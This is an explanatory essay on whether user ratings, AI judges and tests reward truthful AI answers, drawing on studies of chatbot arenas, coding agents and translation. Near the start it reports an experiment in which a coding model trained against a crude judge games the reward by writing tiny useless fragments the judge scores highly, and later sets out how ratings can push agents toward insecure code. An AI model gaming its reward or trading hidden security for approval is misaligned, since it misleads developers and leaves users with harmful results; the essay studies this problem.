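Reddy M and Karmakar compared an AI judge's corrections with corrections from real outcomes during training. They trained a small model (1.5 billion parameters) to write Python programs, and rewarded it using a deliberately simple judge that predicted from the look of the code whether a program would pass its tests. In two versions of the experiment, they updated this simple judge every 25 steps with new labels for a tenth of the programs. The table shows the scores after 400 steps, on a scale from 0 to 1.

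| How the reward was corrected | Score the model trained on | Score from running the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| An AI model labeled 10% of programs | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Test results labeled 10% of programs | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Tests on every program, no judge | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Without correction, the model's real score rose to about 0.62 and then fell sharply, while the judge's score kept climbing. By the end, the model was writing tiny, useless fragments that the judge scored highly. Correcting the judge with labels from an AI model prevented much of the damage, but those labels were wrong by 0.32 on average, and the judge learned their errors. Correcting it with real test results worked better. The table comes from a single run of each version, with a small model and a crude judge.

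The developer's choice of which answers to label also matters. A random audit is the right way to estimate accuracy, but most of its labels go to answers that the judge already scores correctly. In Reddy M and Karmakar's artificial programming tasks, 300 labels on the programs that the judge currently rated highest improved the judge more than 3,000 labels on random programs. On real Python code this advantage disappeared, and they couldn't explain why.

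Labeling a tenth of the programs was cheap because a computer could run the tests, but flawed tests could still produce wrong labels. To do the same for advice about leases, a developer would have to pay a lawyer for every label.

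## Which kinds of task let user ratings reward truth

User ratings are cheap to collect for any question, but whether they can replace automated tests or a lawyer's opinion depends on the kind of task.

### What an expert's check costs

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu sort tasks with a formula for what it costs to have an expert check the work:

checking cost = wage × feedback delay ÷ experience

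The wage is the price of the expert's time. The feedback delay can range from milliseconds, for a typo that stops a program from running, to years, for an investment in a new company. The formula divides by experience, meaning the expert's practice with similar cases, because an experienced person can often foresee how a decision will turn out instead of waiting. The whole delay counts even if the expert spends only an hour on the work, because the economists think of checking as taking responsibility until the outcome appears.

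Suppose a beginner's wage and experience are both 1, and we count the delay in days. If an error in a script shows up the same day, a beginner's check costs 1 × 1 ÷ 1 = 1. Now suppose a café owner asks an AI system where to open a second branch, and it will take two years of sales to show whether the advice was good. A check by a consultant with ten times the beginner's experience and five times the wage costs 5 × 730 ÷ 10 = 365. If nobody will pay more than 50 for a check, somebody will check the script but not the café's location.

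Hiring an expert doesn't always make checking cheaper. If the consultant charges twenty times the beginner's wage, the check costs 20 × 730 ÷ 10 = 1,460, twice what the beginner would cost. The economists call this "verification cost disease" and expect it in the most advanced fields, where they think the wages of the few people able to check the work could rise faster than the speed at which they check it.

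They then compare two costs with two limits. It pays to use an AI system when it costs less than a worker's wage, and a check is affordable when it costs less than the verification budget. This gives four zones:

| | The check is affordable | The check is unaffordable |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system is cheaper than a worker | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| The AI system costs more than a worker | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

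The script belongs in the Safe Industrial Zone, while the café's location belongs in the Runaway Risk Zone because a chatbot will recommend a street in seconds. As computing gets cheaper, tasks move from the bottom row to the top. Checks depend on human time and don't get cheaper at the same rate, so the economists expect the Runaway Risk Zone to grow.

### Why the formula doesn't fit ordinary users

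The formula gives the cost of hiring an expert, but people who rate chatbot answers check them using their own time and knowledge. How much effort they put in also depends on what they personally stand to lose. An employer might pay a lawyer to read a contract, while the employee who asked the chatbot about it has nothing to lose and presses thumbs-up without checking.

The formula also counts a long delay as a lot of effort. Because of the six-month wait, it gives the stain on a garden bench 180 times the checking effort of the script, although the owner only has to look at the bench in spring.

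Other checks take a lot of work but no waiting. The facts in an essay on the history of coffee are already settled, so the delay is close to zero. By the formula, checking the essay takes almost no effort, even though looking up 40 claims takes two hours. You could count the two hours as part of the delay, but then the formula would no longer separate work from waiting.

The economists also suggest that chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code caught on first because people can verify the results in seconds. That seems right for a picture of a violin, but in seconds people can see only whether a chatbot's answer is fluent and on topic, and a false answer can be both.

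### Twelve kinds of task

The table below keeps working time, delay, knowledge and stakes separate. Its entries are judgments about a typical user, not measurements.

| Task | Time to check | Delay | Knowledge needed | Stakes | Do ratings reward truth? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle or timetable with stated constraints | Minutes | None | The rules | Low to medium | Yes |
| Script run on the user's own data | Minutes | None | What the result should look like | Medium | Mostly |
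| Spreadsheet formula | A minute or two | None, or until an unusual case turns up | Arithmetic | Medium | Mostly |
| Factual lookup with a link | A minute | None | How to read the source | Usually low | Doubtful |
| Summary of a document the user has read | Minutes | None | The document | Low to medium | Mostly |
| Summary of a document the user hasn't read | As long as reading it | None | The subject | Low to high | No |
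| Translation into a language the user can't read | Impossible alone | Until a reader replies | The language | Low to high | No |
| Restaurant tip | One meal | Hours or days | Their own taste | Low | Yes, after the meal |
| Medical advice | Hours, or a visit to a doctor | Days to years | Medicine | High | Rarely |
| Legal brief | Minutes per citation, days for the argument | Months | Law | High | Only for the citations |
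| Market forecast | Seconds, once the date arrives | Weeks to years | None for the price, a lot for the skill behind the forecast | High | No |
| Long essay | Hours | None | How to judge sources | Low | No |

A single bad entry can be enough to make the ratings useless, because strengths in other columns don't make up for it. Checking a long essay requires no waiting and no rare knowledge, but hardly anyone will spend hours on it before rating the answer.

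Low stakes matter less when people check an answer by using it. You find out whether a restaurant is good by eating there and whether a script works by running it, without having to decide to check. But you can repeat the year a bridge opened without ever reading the linked page, and nothing will go wrong if the year is false. It is therefore doubtful that ratings reward truth for lookups, even though a lookup takes no longer to check than a puzzle.

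A spreadsheet formula is quick to check, but the check can miss errors. A formula for average monthly sales may be right for every month you try and still count a missing month as zero. Checking a summary of a document you have read has a similar weakness. You will probably notice a sentence that contradicts the document, but not a missing point that you had forgotten yourself. Ratings of a restaurant recommendation reward truth only about whether the recommendation worked out, since you still don't know whether the place next door was better.

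The market forecast gets a "no" even though anyone can look up the price when the date arrives. Suppose share prices rise in two years out of three. A chatbot that always says "up" will be right 67% of the time without knowing anything about markets, and it will get nearly the same ratings as a chatbot that is right 70% of the time through skill. Medical advice gets "rarely" because a few cases are easy to check, such as how to remove a splinter. In most other cases, the patient can't tell whether the advice helped or the problem went away on its own.

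### Answers that users can only partly check

Users can easily check some parts of many AI answers but not others. If you ask an AI system for a web page with a booking form, you can find out within a minute whether the form accepts a booking, but you can't easily tell whether a stranger can read everyone else's bookings.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) tested coding agents, AI systems that write software with little supervision. More than 70% of the agent-written code that worked correctly had vulnerabilities an attacker could exploit, and adding instructions to the prompt wasn't enough to solve the problem. The paper describes its benchmark as challenging, and coding agents have improved since, so the rate for an everyday booking form may be lower now. *SecureVibeBench* (2025) suggests that agents struggle to write code that is both correct and secure partly because models learn from public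 code that contains many vulnerabilities, and partly because the software that turns a model into an agent doesn't emphasize security.

Ratings can make this problem worse when security inconveniences users in ways they notice. Suppose half of the working booking pages an AI system writes are secure and make visitors log in, while the rest are insecure and skip the login. Suppose also that 70% of users give the secure pages a thumbs-up, compared with 80% for the insecure ones. Using the idealized formula for RLHF from earlier, with each page's approval rate as its score and strong training (β = 10), the share of secure pages falls from 50% to 27%. Even if hackers attack one insecure page in a hundred before its owner rates it, and all those owners press thumbs-down, approval of insecure pages only falls to 79.2%.

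Ratings can also skew how an agent divides its effort. An agent with time for twenty tests before it delivers a web page can use some to check the booking form and others to try to break into the site. Only the tests on the form can improve its ratings, so training on ratings favors an agent that never attempts a break-in.

Users can also check only part of a translation. If you can't read Japanese and a chatbot translates a Japanese letter from your landlord, you can see whether the English is smooth but not whether it has the same meaning as the letter. Research cited in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025) found that people use fluency as a shortcut for judging overall quality, and that errors in fluency affect their trust more than errors in meaning. If the letter allows you to stay until March unless the landlord needs the room, a translation that drops the awkward condition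 may read better and get the higher rating.

When you have your own text translated into a language you don't know, you can't even judge the fluency. According to *Translation in the Hands of Many* (2025), people often have the result translated back into their own language to see whether it still matches. This would expose a missing condition, but it can hide other errors. If the system translates "bank" into French as "rive", the side of a river, translating it back may well produce "bank" again.

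The Straits Times' *How can we tell good AI from bad?* gives other examples, including engineering calculations that seem fine for a building that will collapse in the first storm, and prose full of invented facts. It points out that such failures matter even if they are rare and the average quality is excellent. A developer looking at average ratings would see only the excellent average. The article also quotes the economist Joshua Gans, who says that people don't know which tasks AI does well and which it does badly. Ratings don't reveal this either if the failures are in the part that users don't see.

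A developer can score the hidden part separately, for example by running a security scanner on each booking page and subtracting 0.2 from the score if it finds a hole. If the scanner finds every hole, insecure pages score 0.6, and the same training raises the share of secure pages from 50% to 73%. If it finds only half of them, the share of secure pages instead falls to 39%, and 53% of all pages have a hole that the scanner can't find. The developer also has to know that the hidden part exists before it can score it.

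### Votes on mathematics

The best evidence on how often users prefer correct answers comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analyzed 135,634 votes from April to July 2025, including votes on 2,773 mathematics questions with a definite answer. Two AI models marked the answers, and the researchers kept the 2,143 questions on which both models gave the same marks.

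In 23% of these cases, exactly one of the two answers was correct, and voters chose it 74% of the time. The other 26% includes ties, so the correct answer led the wrong one by at least 48 percentage points. This is a strong lean towards truth, but some of it may come from style, because a model that gets the mathematics right may also write better explanations. The researchers also left out the questions on which the two AI markers disagreed, which were probably harder for voters too.

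Arena voters often misjudged answers that involved complex formulas or precise calculations, such as discounts, taxes and square roots. Anyone can check a discount on a phone in a few seconds, so at least some of these voters could have checked and didn't. Visitors to Arena are often just trying out models and don't need the answer.

In 67% of the cases both answers were correct, and voters still picked a winner 56% of the time. So more than half of the votes for a winner were choices between two correct answers, even if every other pair produced a winner. These votes can't reward truth, because neither answer is more correct. They do reward style, but no single style, since half of the winning answers were notably concise and nearly half were notably elaborate. Voters also picked a winner 79% of the time when the prompt was just a greeting, such as "hi there", although the replies were often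 almost the same.

Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations of AI models, reports a much worse figure. It disagreed with 52% of the 500 Arena votes it reviewed. In one example, the winning answer had invented a line from *The Wizard of Oz*. But random votes would disagree with a perfect judge only about half the time, so Surge AI's figure would mean that voters do no better than chance, which is hard to reconcile with their record in mathematics. The sample covered more than mathematics, and careful people can prefer different answers to many prompts, so the votes Surge AI disagreed with were not necessarily wrong. The company also benefits if people distrust free votes.

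### Votes on code

*BigCodeArena* (2025) let people run the code from two models before voting. Two programmers with more than five years of experience then judged 470 of the conversations again, also by running the code, spending up to ten minutes on each. They agreed with the original votes 80.4% and 86.0% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (83.2%).

This is encouraging for the parts of a program that people can see. But the experts judged which program they preferred, not whether it was correct, and they looked at the same running programs as the voters. If both programs had a security hole, experts and voters could have agreed on which was better and still missed it. Many of the remaining disagreements were about pairs of programs that both ran but handled inputs or error messages differently.

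In *Copilot Arena* (2025), developers choose between two code suggestions in their editor while they work. Their choices rank models noticeably differently from standard tests, on which smaller models tend to do better than they do with developers. Developers may be noticing real problems that the tests miss, or they may be choosing code that looks right. Deciding between these explanations would require a separate measurement of correctness.

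Running the code also seems to help beginners judge answers. In *Prompt-Based Cost-Effective Evaluation and Operation of ChatGPT* (2025), programming students assessed whether ChatGPT's comments on faulty programs pointed out real errors. The students were accurate only for a very simple program with a single fault. In many cases, those who judged the comments correctly had followed ChatGPT's advice and run the program. In *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (2025), the 27 physics students who had received correct feedback rated its correctness 4.3 out of 5 on average, and the nine who had received incorrect feedback rated it 4.0. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with only nine students in one group, the study could easily have missed a real one.

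In the Arena data, the ranking of models on data processing and analysis differed more from the overall ranking than in any other category. Three of Anthropic's Claude models were in the top five for this category, although none was in the overall top 20. Jung and colleagues asked a language model to explain these wins, and its explanation was correctness and precision with structured data. That would fit the table, since people can often see whether a program has sorted their own figures properly. But the explanation is a language model's guess about what voters were thinking.

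### Votes on answers with sources

Voters don't seem to use links much, even though links should make factual answers easy to check. *Search Arena* (2025) collected votes on AI systems that search the web, and estimated how much each kind of citation affected an answer's chance of winning. Citations that supported the claim had a coefficient of 0.29, and irrelevant ones had a similar 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Someone who opened the links would prefer supporting citations to irrelevant ones, so most voters probably counted the links or just liked seeing them.

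Voters did better on questions about scientific literature. *SciArena* (2025) reports that its voters clearly preferred citations that were relevant and attached to the right claim. They also favored long answers less strongly than Search Arena voters did, with a coefficient of 0.14 compared with 0.33. These voters presumably know more about the subject and may recognize a paper without opening it, so the same link would be a much better check for them than for a casual user.

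*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human judges marked down answers whose citations didn't match the reference list. Readers can spot such a mismatch by scrolling down, without reading any of the sources. The judges also preferred fewer but more varied citations, so the preference for more citations in Search Arena isn't universal.

There is little evidence for factual answers without links. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) fact-checked 50 conversations and found only 12 responses that made factual claims, nine of them with at least one error. In two cases the user picked the option with the most mistakes. Twelve responses are far too few to estimate a rate, but two of the conversations show how much the user matters. An expert on Italian comics kept testing the chatbot until it made something up. Another user asked about the safety of COVID vaccines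 and dismissed the correct answers as propaganda. Easier checking wouldn't help the second user much, because they would still have to trust the source.

### Feedback from deployed assistants

An AI system's developer learns more from a correction in words than from a thumbs-down. *Iterate Until Retrieved* (2026) studied two assistants that companies use to support their software products. In a sample of 5,000 pieces of feedback, 42.3% of the feedback on the chat assistant contained a factual correction specific enough to reuse, compared with 21.5% for the assistant that suggests replies to support tickets. People who correct a support assistant probably know the product fairly well, but these figures measure how often users offered a correction, not how often the correction was right.

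Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, looked for complaints in public collections of chatbot conversations. A language model classified only 47.9% of them as applying to everyone who asked the same question. The rest were personal. For example, one user asked for a pasta recipe and then said that it should be vegan. Two models then tried to improve the answers, with and without seeing the complaint. The larger one resolved the problem 70% of the time without the complaint and 89% with it. For the smaller one, the rates were 26% and 53%.

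These gains are less certain than they look, because an AI judge decided whether each revision had dealt with the complaint, and a revision can satisfy a mistaken complaint. On the real conversations, the judge also agreed with human reviewers only slightly more often than chance. In a cleaner test, the researchers planted errors in good answers, and the judge and reviewers agreed well. In that test, feedback raised the larger model's success from 86.3% to 95.6% and the smaller one's from 42.7% to 77.9%. But the model that planted each error also wrote the feedback, so the simulated users were never wrong.

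Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that using the content of users' feedback helped on short questions but not on longer and more complex ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think the usual method of evaluation hides the benefit, because an AI judge compares the two revised answers and often chooses the wrong one. When they looked at real complaints that the larger model had resolved only when it saw the feedback, they found that the judge preferred the repaired answer in just 34% of cases.

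They also found that a model is a worse judge on problems it can't solve alone. When the larger model compared the smaller model's answers, it picked the repaired one 87.7% of the time when it could have fixed the error without help, and 72.2% of the time when it needed the feedback. A developer who lets an AI judge decide whether user feedback is useful may therefore undervalue the corrections that only users could have made.

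### Tasks without a good measurement

The closest measurement for summaries and other answers based on a text comes from *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026). Eight annotators, with the source text in front of them, compared 96 pairs of answers and called 39 pairs equally good. In the other 57, they agreed with an AI system's correctness score 41 times (72%, with a margin of error from 59% to 82%). This is compatible with ratings mostly rewarding truth when users have read the document. But the annotators weren't ordinary users, and the AI system's scores may be wrong.

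In the medical advice experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, people agreed with right answers 31 points more often than with wrong ones. Right answers led by at least 48 points in the mathematics votes, which fits the order in the table, although people judged one answer at a time in the experiment and chose between two in the votes.

There seems to be no published comparison of ordinary users' ratings with correctness for timetables, spreadsheet formulas, translations into a language the user can't read, legal briefs, market forecasts, long essays or restaurant tips. For restaurant tips, correctness mostly means that the user liked the meal.

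Some questions have no agreed truth for ratings to reward, so they fail the first of Wei's five conditions. Jung and colleagues found 1,158 Arena prompts about political or historical disputes, such as which side is right in a war. When one answer took a side and the other presented several views, users preferred the one that took a side in 54% of the 81 votes that weren't ties, which could easily be chance.

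A developer could fill many of the gaps with its own logs. For each kind of task, it would need about 200 right and 200 wrong answers that look equally good, with one user rating for each, to measure the difference in approval to within about 10 percentage points. Spreadsheet formulas would be easy to include because a computer can test them on unusual cases. Translations would need bilingual readers to check them, and a five-year market forecast couldn't be checked until the five years had passed.
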